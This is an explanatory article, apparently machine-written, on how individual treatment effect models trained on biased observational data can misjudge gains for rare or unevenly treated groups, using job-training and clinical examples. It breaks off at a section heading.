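# Fairness of individual treatment effect models trained on biased observational data

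## What is an individual treatment effect model, and how can it be unfair?

An individual treatment effect model predicts how much a treatment, service or offer would change the outcome of a person with given characteristics. A hospital might use one to judge which patients a drug would help, and an employment office might use one to judge which jobseekers a course would get back to work. These models often learn from observational data, meaning records in which people or institutions chose who received the treatment, because experiments that assign treatment at random are expensive and sometimes impossible. Acting on the predictions can be unfair if the model underestimates how much a group would gain. An organisation that gives the treatment to the people with the largest predicted gains will then pass over members of that group who would have benefited.

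In *Priority to unemployed immigrants?*, Cockx, Lechner and Bollens (2019) studied job training in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium, using the records of about 60,000 people who had lost their jobs between December 2014 and June 2016. Only about 6% got a training place. Short vocational courses, lasting under six months, added an average of 3.4 months of work over the next two and a half years. The gain was 5.8 months for people born abroad and 2.1 months for people born in Belgium. Caseworkers assigned the places about as well as a lottery would have. The researchers then simulated a rule that kept the number of places fixed and gave priority to people with the largest predicted gains. Among the people whose assignment changed, this rule increased months in work by about 14%. A version that kept swapping pairs of jobseekers until no swap helped increased them by 19%.

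A simplified form of the rule gave training essentially to recent immigrants over the age of 28. This result depends entirely on the model's estimates. If the model had understated how much immigrants gain, the same kind of rule would have given them fewer places. Nobody could have found the mistake in later records, because those don't show how people who missed the course would have done if they had taken it.

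### What the models estimate

Statisticians use potential outcomes to describe the problem. For one jobseeker, let Y(1) be the number of months she would work over the next two and a half years if she took the course, and Y(0) the number if she did not. Her individual treatment effect (ITE) is Y(1) − Y(0). She either takes the course or doesn't, so the records contain only one of Y(1) and Y(0).

What a model can estimate is an average over people who look alike on paper. Write x for everything the records hold about a person before treatment. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is then

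$$\tau(x) = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,],$$

where E stands for the average over everyone with that profile. "Individual" treatment effect models estimate this quantity, whatever their name suggests. Johansson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes*, had called it the ITE in their own earlier papers and dropped the label as imprecise.

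Suppose that half of the jobseekers with profile x would work six months more after the course and the other half two months less. The average effect τ(x) is then +2 months, but nobody has that effect, and a recommendation to take the course is wrong for half of them. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)*, shows that when an unrecorded characteristic changes how people respond, a person's true effect can have the opposite sign to the estimate even if the analyst has made no error. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, repeat the warning for precision medicine. The ITE itself may be less fixed than the notation implies, since Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, point out that the effect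 on the same person can vary with the time of treatment and with chance.

The group average treatment effect (GATE) is the average effect across everyone in a group, such as women or people over 65. The 5.8 and 2.1 months above are GATEs. Averages over wider groups are easier to estimate precisely. In the Flemish data, 99% of the individual-level estimates for short vocational training were positive, but only about 34% were statistically distinguishable from zero. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Persson, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's CATE estimates, averaged over a group, can differ from the GATE even when the data come from a randomised experiment. This can happen because training minimises error over the whole population, and an overestimate in one group can offset an underestimate in another.

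### Three assumptions

An analyst would like to read τ(x) off the records by comparing treated and untreated people with the same profile:

$$\tau(x) = E[\,Y \mid X = x, T = 1\,] - E[\,Y \mid X = x, T = 0\,].$$

Here T is 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for the rest, and Y is the recorded outcome. The right-hand side contains only observed variables, and it equals the CATE under three assumptions.

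Consistency means that a treated person's recorded outcome is her Y(1), and an untreated person's is her Y(0). It fails when one label covers different treatments. If "training" means a welding course for some people and a CV workshop for others, there is no single Y(1) to estimate. The Flemish study left out several small programmes partly because they were too varied to group. Analysts usually also assume that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. This assumption would fail if a hundred new welders competed for ten jobs.

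No unmeasured confounding means that, among people with the same x, who got the treatment was unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Johansson and his co-authors give two examples in which this fails. Richer patients may have better access to a drug and do better regardless of it, and job training may go to people motivated enough to ask for it. If wealth or motivation is missing from the records, the model's estimate of the drug's or the training's effect will include its influence. Confounding can also make a treatment look worse than it is. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues, 2025) examines intensive-care patients with sepsis, some of whom received albumin, a blood protein, in their intravenous fluids. These patients were sicker to begin with: 80% were on drugs to raise their blood pressure, against 42% of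 the others. Randomised trials find no average effect of albumin on deaths, and the researchers got that result from the hospital records only as they adjusted for more of the differences between the two groups.

Cockx and colleagues dropped intensive counselling from their study in Flanders because it failed a placebo test, which looks for an "effect" where none can exist. Their records also omit work done abroad, so work histories are incomplete for the immigrants whose gains look largest. The researchers argue that age and education partly make up for the missing information, and their placebo test for the remaining programmes showed no particular problem among the foreign-born. That is reassuring, though a placebo test can detect only some kinds of confounding.

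Overlap means that people of every profile had some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. Formally, the propensity score e(x), the probability that a person with profile x received the treatment, lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a clinic gave a drug only to patients over 30, its records contain no data on the drug's effect in 25-year-olds. The data on Dutch language training in Flanders also lacked overlap. Almost everyone who took the training was a foreigner with limited Dutch, so too few comparable people had gone without it for the study to evaluate the one programme aimed specifically at immigrants.

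Doutreligne and his co-authors note that overlap is the only one of these assumptions that an analyst can check against the data. Including more characteristics in the records makes a missing confounder less likely, but it also makes overlap harder to achieve, because it is harder to find treated and untreated people who match on all of them.

### How the estimates are made

The simplest method, the T-learner (T for "two"), fits one model to the treated people and another to the untreated, predicts both outcomes for each person, and subtracts the untreated prediction from the treated one. An S-learner uses a single model with treatment as one of many inputs. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) explains that this model can give the treatment too little weight, which biases the estimated effects towards zero. The T-learner avoids this problem, but its two models make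 separate errors that subtraction does not reliably cancel.

Doubly robust learners add a model of the propensity score. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) lays out the steps. The analyst fits outcome models f₁ and f₀ for treated and untreated people, fits e(x), and then computes for every person a "pseudo-outcome":

$$\tilde{y} = f_1(x) - f_0(x) + \frac{t - e(x)}{e(x)\,(1 - e(x))}\,\bigl(y - f_t(x)\bigr).$$

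The first part of the pseudo-outcome is the T-learner's estimate. The second part corrects it using the model's prediction error, with more weight for people whose treatment was unlikely. For example, a jobseeker with a 20% chance of a place on a course gets one. The models predict that she will work 12 months without the course and 15 with it, and she actually works 17. Her pseudo-outcome is 3 + (17 − 15)/0.2, or 13 months. This is implausible as an estimate of her own effect, but the average pseudo-outcome over many people with her profile approaches τ(x) as long as either the outcome models or the propensity model is correct. A final regression of the pseudo-outcomes on x does this averaging.

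Causal forests, which the Flemish study used, search directly for differences in effect. A causal tree repeatedly splits the sample by recorded characteristics until the people in each final group are similar. It then estimates the effect in each group as the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated people. A single tree is unstable because a different first split changes everything below it, so the forest averages many trees grown on random subsamples. The Flemish version also penalised splits that did not reduce the differences between programme participants and non-participants.

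All of these methods rely on the same three assumptions. Double robustness protects against a badly specified model but not against a confounder that wasn't recorded.

### From an estimate to a decision

A treatment rule, Z, turns estimates into decisions. The simplest rule is to treat a person if their predicted effect exceeds a threshold, c, which reflects cost or side effects. When places are scarce, the office ranks people by predicted effect and treats them in that order until the places are filled, which sets the threshold. With several programmes on offer, the rule can assign each person the programme with the best predicted outcome for them.

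Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2007), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, call this last approach targeting. They contrast it with profiling, which predicts only Y(0), for instance the risk of long unemployment without help, and sends the people at highest risk to the most intensive services. Profiling finds the people who gain most only if people at higher risk also gain more. This was roughly true in Flanders, where predicted gains were larger for people with worse prospects, but Behncke and her co-authors cite earlier work in which the link between risk and gain was weak.

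A prediction can affect people only if someone acts on it, as their own study shows. In 2005 they gave half the caseworkers in some Swiss employment offices a program that ranked courses for each client. The trial covered 21 offices and 35,390 jobseekers, according to J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*, a summary by a research network that runs field experiments. For nearly two-thirds of the jobseekers, the caseworker never looked at the program's report. Whether or not the caseworker had the program, 29% of clients ended up in one of the courses it rated best.

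The same prediction can also be used for opposite policies. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, contrast employment offices that give courses to the people at highest risk of long unemployment with offices that deny them courses because they consider them hopeless. Austria's employment service planned to focus on people with middling prospects. Overstating immigrants' risk makes them more likely to get a course under the first policy and less likely under the second. Zezulka and Genin conclude that it often makes no sense to call a predictor fair or unfair without considering the policy it is used for.

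### Three meanings of "bias"

In statistics, an estimate is biased when its average over many samples differs from τ(x). An unmeasured confounder causes this kind of bias. A sample is biased when it differs from the target population, the people on whom the model will be used. The Flemish study excluded people with disabilities and people over 55 for sensible reasons, but an office that applied its model to them would have no data from these groups to support the estimates. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on the concepts behind algorithmic bias, gives the example of a survey sign-up sheet posted too high on the wall for some people to reach. It treats both meanings of bias as value-neutral and distinguishes them because an estimate can be biased even when the sample is random. If an unrepresentative sample is the only fault, adding people from the missing groups fixes it.

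In everyday use, bias means unjust treatment of a group, and more data alone is not enough to establish that. In Flanders, women made up 31% of the people in short vocational training and 49% of those who took no programme. Preferences, the trades on offer and caseworkers' assumptions could each produce this gap, and people who agreed on the cause could still disagree about whether the gap was unjust.

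Accurate estimates of treatment effects can lead to an assignment rule that many people would reject. Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, imagine that women gain more from vocational training and men from computer courses. A rule that maximises employment would then assign every woman to vocational training and every man to a computer course. Removing sex from the inputs does not prevent this if other inputs, such as previous occupation, carry the same information.

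### The ordinary group criteria

Most fairness research grew up around plain prediction, where a model says yes or no (will this defendant reoffend?) and the truth later comes out. Its criteria compare groups that differ in a protected attribute, A, such as race, sex or age:

- Demographic parity: the model gives a positive prediction to the same share of each group.
- True positive rate: of the people who turn out to have the outcome, the share for whom the model predicted it.
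- False positive rate: of the people who turn out not to have it, the share for whom the model predicted it.
- Equalized odds: both of these rates are the same in every group.
- Calibration: of the people with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% have the outcome, whichever group they belong to.

These generally cannot all hold at once. In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) compare two groups of 100 patients, with outcome rates of 20% and 30%. A test that is right for 80% of the people with the outcome and 80% of those without it has equal error rates in both groups, but a positive result means a 50% chance of the outcome in the first group and about 63% in the second. To make a positive result mean the same thing in both groups, the false positive rate in the second group has to rise from 20% to about 39%. Effect models have a further difficulty, because no one can observe whether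 the treatment helped a given person.

### Two kinds of counterfactual

Causal approaches to fairness consider what would have happened if either the treatment or the protected attribute had been different. "How would she have fared without the course?" changes the treatment, and the answer is Y(0). "What would the office have decided had she been a man?" changes the protected attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) uses the second kind of question to define a decision as fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with whatever follows from membership, perhaps schooling and work history, changed as well. This is a much stronger requirement than treating a woman the same as a man with the same CV. Later variants, which *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) reviews, allow the attribute to influence the decision along some causal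 paths but not others.

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) explains that in the attribute version, the protected attribute takes the place of the treatment and the decision is the outcome. "Without the course" describes something an office could do, since it can withhold a course, but no office can change a person's sex or race. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) describes a dispute over whether a counterfactual about such a change is well defined when nobody has specified how the change would come about.

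### Polar and non-polar decisions

Paulus and Kent, who write about medicine, argue that fairness is at stake only in decisions they call polar, where everyone wants the same result. For example, every patient on a transplant list wants to rank high, and every parent wants a low score from a tool that screens for child abuse. In such decisions, either one person's gain is another's loss or the person's interests conflict with the institution's, so the competing claims need a fair settlement. A decision is non-polar when the best choice differs by person and both patient and doctor want the prediction to be right, as when they weigh a drug's benefits against its harms. Paulus and Kent hold that including race in the model can improve non-polar decisions for every group if race carries information that the other inputs lack.

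Whether a decision is polar depends on how an institution uses the model. The decision is polar when the Flemish office rations a popular course, but looks non-polar when the office has room for everyone and is choosing between courses. Orientation training, which helps people settle on an occupation, cut time in work by 1.4 months on average, so it is useful to know if someone is predicted to gain little from it. Bearth's example shows that the distinction is not always clear, since a government may object to sending all women to one course and all men to another even if each course suits the people in it. Compulsion makes the distinction even less clear. In Switzerland, jobseekers who refused a programme could lose their benefits, so some would have wanted a high score and others a low one.

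Errors can also cause harm when a decision is non-polar. If a model underestimates how much women gain from computer courses, it will assign women to the wrong course even when there are places for everyone.

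## Why are effect estimates worse for groups that are rare or rarely treated in the data?

Even without unmeasured confounding, effect estimates can be much less accurate for some groups than for others. This can happen because a group has few members in the data, or few who received the treatment. It can also happen because the estimation method pulls the group's estimate towards the majority's, or because the people in the data differ from the target population.

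### Few members and few treated members

Suppose an employment office offers a course and records whether each jobseeker has a job a year later. The course raises the chance of a job by 10 percentage points in both a majority and a minority group. The office doesn't know this, and will offer the course to a group if it estimates that the gain for that group exceeds 5 points. Its records cover 9,000 people from the majority, half of whom took the course, and 1,000 from the minority, only 50 of whom did.

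The office compares the share in work among people who took the course and people who didn't, separately in each group. For a group of n people with propensity score e, the standard error of this estimate (the typical size of its random error) is

$$SE = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\,e\,(1-e)}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, about 0.5 for a yes-or-no outcome with roughly even odds. The standard error comes to about 1.05 points for the majority and 7.3 points for the minority. Chance alone almost never pushes the majority's estimate below 5 points. It pushes the minority's estimate below 5 points about 25% of the time, and the office then wrongly refuses the whole group, because it has one estimate for all of them.

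The group's size explains only part of this. If half of the minority had taken the course, the standard error would be 3.2 points and the office would wrongly refuse them about 6% of the time. But because only 50 took it, adding records of another 9,000 minority jobseekers who never did would lower the standard error only from 7.3 to 7.1 points.

Noise can increase a group's share of places as well as reduce it. If the true gain were 2 points in both groups, the office should offer the course to neither, but it would wrongly offer it to the minority about 34% of the time. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) shows that when candidates compete for a fixed number of places, the group with noisier estimates gets more than its share if fewer than half of the candidates can succeed, and less if more than half can. In that analysis, every candidate has a separate random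 error. An effect model can make the same error for everyone in a group, so the whole group may gain or lose together.

### Why effects are harder to estimate than outcomes

The same office could predict quite well how minority jobseekers fare without the course, because it has data on 950 who didn't take it, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points. An effect is the difference between two such estimates, each made from separate data, and the errors in both add to its uncertainty. The standard error of the effect is twice that of the group's average outcome even if half the group takes the course, and 4.6 times if only 5% do.

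The effect is also usually smaller than the outcome. An error of 1.6 points in the predicted outcome matters little if 45% of people find work anyway, but an error of 7.3 points in the estimated effect is most of a 10-point gain. So a model can pass the usual tests of predictive accuracy in the minority and still be nearly useless for deciding whether the course helps them. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that outcome predictions can also suffer unequally, because the same estimation error in a shared model can harm predictions for one group more than another if their characteristics differ.

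Effect estimates can be imprecise even for a large group if few people like its members were treated. *Trial emulation and survival analysis for disease incidence registers* (Olarte Parra, Waernbaum and colleagues, 2022) uses Swedish records to compare 1,097 kidney-failure patients who got an immediate transplant with 18,434 who started on dialysis. An immediate transplant was estimated to raise one-year survival by 3 percentage points for both groups, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3 to 4 points for the transplant patients and from −4 to 9 points for the dialysis patients. The estimate for the dialysis patients depends on how people like them fare after an immediate transplant, and the records contain few such cases. For example, more than 5,000 of the dialysis patients had ischaemic heart disease, compared with about 49 of the transplant patients.

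Direct measurements of effect error by group are scarce, partly because researchers know the true effects only when they simulate the outcomes. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) provides related evidence from two intensive-care databases, one with about 31,000 White and 4,000 Black patients and the other with about 4,000 and 400. In partly simulated versions of these data, the researchers varied the smaller group's share between 50% and 10%, and both the error and the variance of their estimates tended to rise as the share fell. They judged their method moderately robust to the imbalance in the real data. The study estimated effects of race along particular causal paths, so the result applies to CATEs only by analogy.

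### Pulling a small group towards the majority

An estimate with a standard error of 7.3 points is so imprecise that most methods also use information from the rest of the data. They do this through regularisation, a penalty on complicated models. In an effect model, the penalty usually pulls the estimates for different groups towards each other unless the data give strong evidence of a difference.

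In the example above, this would have been an excellent idea. Both groups gained 10 points, so an office that ignored group membership would have got an accurate estimate for everyone. But suppose instead that the course adds 2 points in the majority, who are 90% of jobseekers, and 10 points in the minority. A model that fits one effect to everyone estimates

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2.8 \text{ points.}$$

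The estimate of 2.8 is below the threshold of 5, so the office refuses everyone, including the group that would gain twice the threshold. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but leave it near 2.8. This calculation assumes that both groups took the course at the same rate. A regression that adjusts for group membership but fits a single effect weights each group by n·e(1 − e), where n is the group's size and e is the share of the group that took the course. If half of the majority and 5% of the minority took it, the estimate drops to about 2.2.

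Most methods shrink only partway. A standard formula gives a group's own estimate a weight of

$$w = \frac{v^2}{v^2 + SE^2}$$

and gives the remaining weight to the overall estimate, where v is the typical spread of true effects between groups. If the analyst expects a spread of about 3 points, the majority's own data get a weight of 0.89 and the minority's get 0.15. The minority's estimate then averages about 3.9 points, still too low for a place on the course. The formula is sensible, in that it gives smaller errors across many groups than relying on each group's own data. The cost falls on a small group whose effect really is unusual. With 50 treated people, the office can hardly distinguish a gain of 10 points from a gain of 2, because the gap is about one standard error.

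When a regularised model finds similar effects everywhere, the result is hard to interpret. *Bayesian Causal Forests for Zero-Inflated Continuous Outcomes* (2026) reanalyses a trial of the cancer drug panitumumab, which added 14.3 days of severe side effects on average, counting overlapping side effects separately. The regularised model estimated an effect within about five days of that average for every subgroup. Using a simpler model without this regularisation, analysts would have reported a credible difference by ECOG score, a measure of how well patients cope with daily life. The researchers trust the regularised result because earlier work on the trial had not established any such difference. That argument is reasonable, but it would not work for a group that nobody had studied. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) derives a limit on how many regions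 of the data can show substantially different effects under its own version of the method.

The choice of groups to pool also matters. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) distinguishes models that shrink estimates across the categories of one characteristic, such as age bands, from models that shrink them across the categories of several characteristics together, such as age and sex. In the second kind, each person belongs to more than one subgroup.

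Pooling can work well even for very small groups. *Treatment effect estimation with Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2021) tested a method that partly pools groups and then reweights the results to match the target population. In simulations, its 95% intervals were well calibrated for five racial and ethnic subgroups, some as small as 1.3% of the target population. A treatment rule that compares only the central estimate with a threshold does not use those intervals.

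### Why a group indicator or a separate model may not help

Adding group membership to a model's inputs does not guarantee accurate effect estimates for each group. In a simple regression, it lets the groups have different average outcomes but still assumes the same treatment effect, unless the analyst also adds an interaction between group and treatment. More flexible methods can learn the interaction from the data, but Persson and colleagues point out that regularisation may drop it. In their simulated experiment, with 150 people in one group and 100 in the other, causal forests, a doubly robust learner and S-, T- and X-learners all had the group indicator as an input but still gave biased estimates of the average effects for the groups. The size and direction of the bias varied by method.

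Fitting a separate model for each group keeps the majority from dominating the minority's estimates, but the minority's model still has only 50 treated people to learn from. It also requires overlap within the group, meaning both treated and untreated people with each profile the model distinguishes. *Bayesian X-Learner* (2026) notes that the T-learner overfits, or mistakes noise for real variation, when one treatment arm has far fewer people than the other.

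The X-learner is meant to address this problem. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (2017) illustrates it with ten treated people and many untreated ones. The analyst fits the two outcome models of the T-learner. For each treated person, she subtracts the predicted untreated outcome from the actual outcome, and for each untreated person, she subtracts the actual outcome from the predicted treated outcome. She then fits models to these differences and combines the models, weighting by the propensity score.

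This helps if the effect follows a simpler pattern than the outcomes do, for example if job prospects vary with age in a complicated way but the course adds about the same at every age. But the number of treated people stays the same. Even if the office knew the minority's untreated outcomes perfectly, 50 treated outcomes would leave a standard error of about 7.1 points, unless the recorded characteristics predicted those outcomes closely.

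*CATE project update (experiments)*, an informal research note, compares several of these fixes on infant health data with simulated outcomes. One split had 27 infants in one group and 719 in the other. The effect estimates were worse for the smaller group, even though the group indicator was always an input. Giving each group its own final layers in a neural network made little difference and often made the estimates worse. Training the network to minimise the error of whichever group had the larger error generally gave a small improvement.

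### When the training sample differs from the target population

African Americans are widely underrepresented in cancer trials despite their higher risk of many cancers (*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, 2021). Routine records don't necessarily solve this, because historically underserved groups are often underrepresented, misrepresented or missing in health data too (*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, 2020).

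If a model's estimate of τ(x) is correct for every profile, it stays correct when the mix of people changes. But a model that simplifies by pooling different profiles can become wrong even on average. The pooled estimate of 2.8 points was right on average for a population that was 10% minority. If the minority makes up 40% of the people who come to the office, the average gain is 5.2 points, which is above the threshold, but the model still recommends refusing everyone.

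Unrecorded differences can cause errors even when they aren't confounders. Suppose the course helps only people who can drive to the employers, but the records omit who can drive. If being able to drive didn't affect who got a place, the estimates are sound for the office that collected the data. They would be too high for a city office where few jobseekers can drive. An average can also depend heavily on a small group. In an example from *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020), the average effect is a benefit of 0.1, but it becomes a harm of 0.18 when the tenth of people who gain most are excluded.

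Analysts can reweight the data to match the target population, and methods such as the one in *Characterizing Underrepresentation when Generalizing Causal Survival Estimates* (2026) help describe who is underrepresented. But reweighting makes the estimates noisier. If the office reweights its records from 10% to 40% minority, the standard error of the overall average effect rises from 1.2 to 3.0 points, because the estimate now depends much more on the same 50 people. Kim, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Transfer Learning of CATE with Kernel Ridge Regression*, treat this as two overlap problems. The training data must overlap with the target population, and the treated must overlap with the untreated within the training data.

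### What analysts do where there is no overlap

Overlap can fail by chance or because a rule bars some people from treatment. If 5% of the minority take a course, there is about a 36% chance that none of 20 minority jobseekers with a given profile took it. More data would fix that, but more data of the same kind won't help when a rule is the cause. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke and so can't have clot-dissolving drugs.

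Without overlap, the data alone cannot determine the CATE. The usual responses are to extrapolate from people with overlap, calculate bounds, or change the population under study (Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026, *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap*).

Most models extrapolate automatically, without any warning. Johansson and colleagues give the example of a straight line fitted to the outcomes of treated people. The line fits them well but is badly wrong for untreated people with different characteristics, because the true relationship is curved.

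Trimming drops people whose propensity score is close to 0 or 1, which changes the population being studied. In the worked example, everyone in the minority has a propensity score of 0.05, so a cut-off of 0.1 would remove all 1,000 of them and nobody from the majority. The estimate for the majority would be precise, but the office would have no estimate for the minority. Similarly, in the Swedish kidney study, only 4 of the 7,112 patients over 75 had received an immediate transplant, so Olarte Parra and colleagues excluded everyone over that age, about a quarter of the adults in the register. They were right not to guess, but their results don't show whether a healthy 78-year-old would benefit.

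Trimming can remove even more of the sample. *Overlap, matching, or entropy weights* (2022) compares health spending among 11,276 White and Asian Americans, with race as the treatment variable. A cut-off of 0.1 left 48% of the sample, and a cut-off of 0.15 left 35%. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, warns that analysts who adjust for many characteristics may have to trim a large share of their data.

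Overlap weighting is an alternative that keeps everyone but gives less weight to people with extreme propensity scores. It still changes whom the average describes. In the worked example, each minority jobseeker counts about a fifth as much as a majority jobseeker, so the minority group's share of the total weight falls from 10% to 2%. *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved* (2026) recommends comparing the result with the ordinary average, because a meaningful gap suggests poor overlap or effects that differ between people.

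Analysts can also improve overlap by not adjusting for information that predicts treatment but not the outcome. Clivio and colleagues prove that this works without biasing the estimated average effect among treated people, but their proof doesn't cover the effect in each group.

Bounds give a range instead of a single estimate. If 45% of a group find work without the course and nobody in the group has taken it, the share who would find work with it could be anything from 0 to 100%. The effect therefore lies between −45 and +55 percentage points, a range too wide to guide a decision.

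Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, narrow the range by assuming that people with similar profiles have similar average outcomes. They limit how steeply outcomes can change from one profile to the next, then relax that limit to see when the conclusion fails. They judge whether a limit is plausible by looking at how steeply outcomes change among people with good overlap.

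The method was tested on 539 people from a randomised trial of financial incentives for unemployed people in Pennsylvania, where the true average effect was known. In the simulated records, the people with the largest and smallest predicted effects rarely got the treatment. The trimmed estimates overstated the effect, and their confidence intervals missed the true value more often as overlap worsened. The new bounds covered the effect among the trimmed people, but the intervals were wider. For a group that institutions have rarely treated, the method still assumes that outcomes change no more steeply than they do among everyone else, and there is little data to check this assumption.

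## What happens when past decisions or records treated groups differently?

Even a very large dataset will not remove errors that arise because institutions selected people for treatment differently in different groups, gave groups different versions of the treatment, recorded some groups' outcomes less accurately, or turned people away before creating a record of them. If a group's estimates are noisy because it has little data, enough data of the right kind will fix them.

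### Confounding that differs by group

Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points for everyone. Without it, 30% of severe cases and 70% of mild cases recover. In each of two groups, A and B, half the patients are severe cases, but the records don't include severity. In group A, doctors prescribed the drug without regard to severity. Group B had worse access to specialists, and only a third of its patients got the drug. Of those who got it, 90% were severe cases, compared with 30% of those who didn't.

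| | Severe cases | Recovery if nobody had the drug | Recorded recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, treated | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Group A, untreated | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Group B, treated | 90% | 34% | 44% |
| Group B, untreated | 30% | 58% | 58% |

A model that compares treated with untreated patients correctly estimates a gain of 10 points in group A but wrongly estimates a harm of 14 points in group B. A hospital that followed the model would stop offering group B a drug that works as well for them as it does for group A.

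Within any group, the comparison is the sum of two quantities:

$$E[Y \mid T=1] - E[Y \mid T=0] = \underbrace{E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T=1]}_{\text{effect on the treated}} + \underbrace{E[Y(0) \mid T=1] - E[Y(0) \mid T=0]}_{\text{baseline gap}}$$

The baseline gap is the difference in how treated and untreated patients would have fared without the drug. It is zero in group A. In group B it is 34 − 58, or −24 points, which makes a gain of 10 look like a harm of 14. The same equation holds among people with the same profile x, so even a model with many inputs has this error unless those inputs capture severity.

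Group B is an extreme case, but a much smaller imbalance would be enough to cause the same error. The baseline gap here is −40 points times the share of severe cases among treated patients minus the share among untreated patients. If the hospital requires a gain of at least 5 points, it will wrongly exclude a group once that difference in shares exceeds 12.5 percentage points. In the sepsis records that Doutreligne and colleagues analysed, the share of patients on blood-pressure drugs differed by 38 percentage points between treated and untreated patients.

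More records of the same kind would only narrow the confidence interval around −14. An overlap check wouldn't detect the confounding either, because a third of group B got the drug. Analysts can calculate bounds on the effect for an assumed strength of confounding, but they can't determine the actual strength from the records.

Confounding can also make a treatment look more effective for a group than it is. If doctors treating group B had given the drug mainly to mild cases, so that 10% of treated and 70% of untreated patients were severe, the model would estimate a gain of 34 points. A hospital short of the drug would then give it to group B first. If the drug actually lowered everyone's chance of recovery by 10 points, the model would still estimate a gain of 14 points for group B, and the hospital would harm those patients by treating them.

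Recording severity solves the problem if the records are accurate. Treated patients then do 10 points better among both severe and mild cases. But if group B's files misclassify one patient in five, with errors in both directions, adjusting for recorded severity moves the average estimate only from −14 to about −9. The quality of diagnosis does vary between groups. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes how lung disease in Black patients disproportionately went undiagnosed or underdiagnosed, which led an American Thoracic Society panel to recommend in 2023 that doctors stop considering race when interpreting lung function tests.

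There is also evidence that severity differs between groups. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025) examines intensive-care records from two countries. Minority patients were more likely to die because of their chronic health, their diagnosis on admission and the severity of their illness. With those factors held equal, they were less likely to die than majority patients. A model without severity would therefore miss something that matters more for some groups than for others, although the study doesn't show that doctors selected patients differently in each group, as the doctors in the example do.

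An analyst without a severity score might use a model to infer one from symptoms and test results. *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities* (2024) proves that if such a model ignores group differences in severity at the first visit, it underestimates severity in the group that arrives sicker and overestimates it in the other. A treatment effect model fitted to both groups with these scores would then treat patients as comparable when one is sicker than the other.

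### The protected attribute as a confounder

Group membership is a confounder if it affected both who got the treatment and how people fared. Removing it from the inputs can then extend an error in one group's estimated effect to everyone. In the example, suppose the two groups are the same size and half of group A got the drug. Pooling them gives a recovery rate of 53.6% among treated patients and 54.6% among the rest. The model now estimates that the drug lowers the recovery rate by 1 percentage point, and the hospital refuses it to both groups.

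Including the attribute protects group A here but leaves group B at −14, because severity remains a confounder. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness through Causal Awareness*, tried to account for both confounders. In their model, the protected attribute and a hidden variable both influence the treatment, the outcome and the other recorded characteristics. A neural network infers the hidden variable from those characteristics, which serve as proxies for, or noisy measurements of, whatever the records omit.

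They tested it on data from an American trial of childcare and home visits for premature infants, with the mother's race (white or non-white) as the protected attribute. They simulated the treatment decisions and outcomes so that they knew the true effects, and hid birth weight, which influenced both the decisions and the outcomes. In harder versions, they also removed the best proxies for birth weight, the infant's head size and how many weeks early it was born.

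| Model | Error in treatment effect, proxies kept | Error, two proxies removed | Gap in correct decisions, proxies kept | Gap, two proxies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 4.51 | 6.03 | 4.2 points | 6.2 points |
| Hidden variable, race as an ordinary input | 3.80 | 5.46 | 3.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Hidden variable, race as a confounder | 3.81 | 5.39 | 3.0 points | 4.7 points |

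The gap in the last two columns is the difference between racial groups in how often the model picked the better option for an infant. Most of the improvement came from modelling the hidden variable. Treating race as a confounder made almost no difference to the error in the treatment effect and narrowed the gap by less than half a point. Losing two proxies worsened the results more than either change improved them.

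The simulation also favored the method because race shifted an infant's outcome by the same amount with and without the treatment, so the true effect never depended on race among otherwise identical infants. The main limitation, which Madras and colleagues acknowledge, is that the records must contain some proxy for every hidden confounder. If they don't, the estimates may be wrong, and the consequences for fairness depend on what is missing.

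### Different treatments under one label

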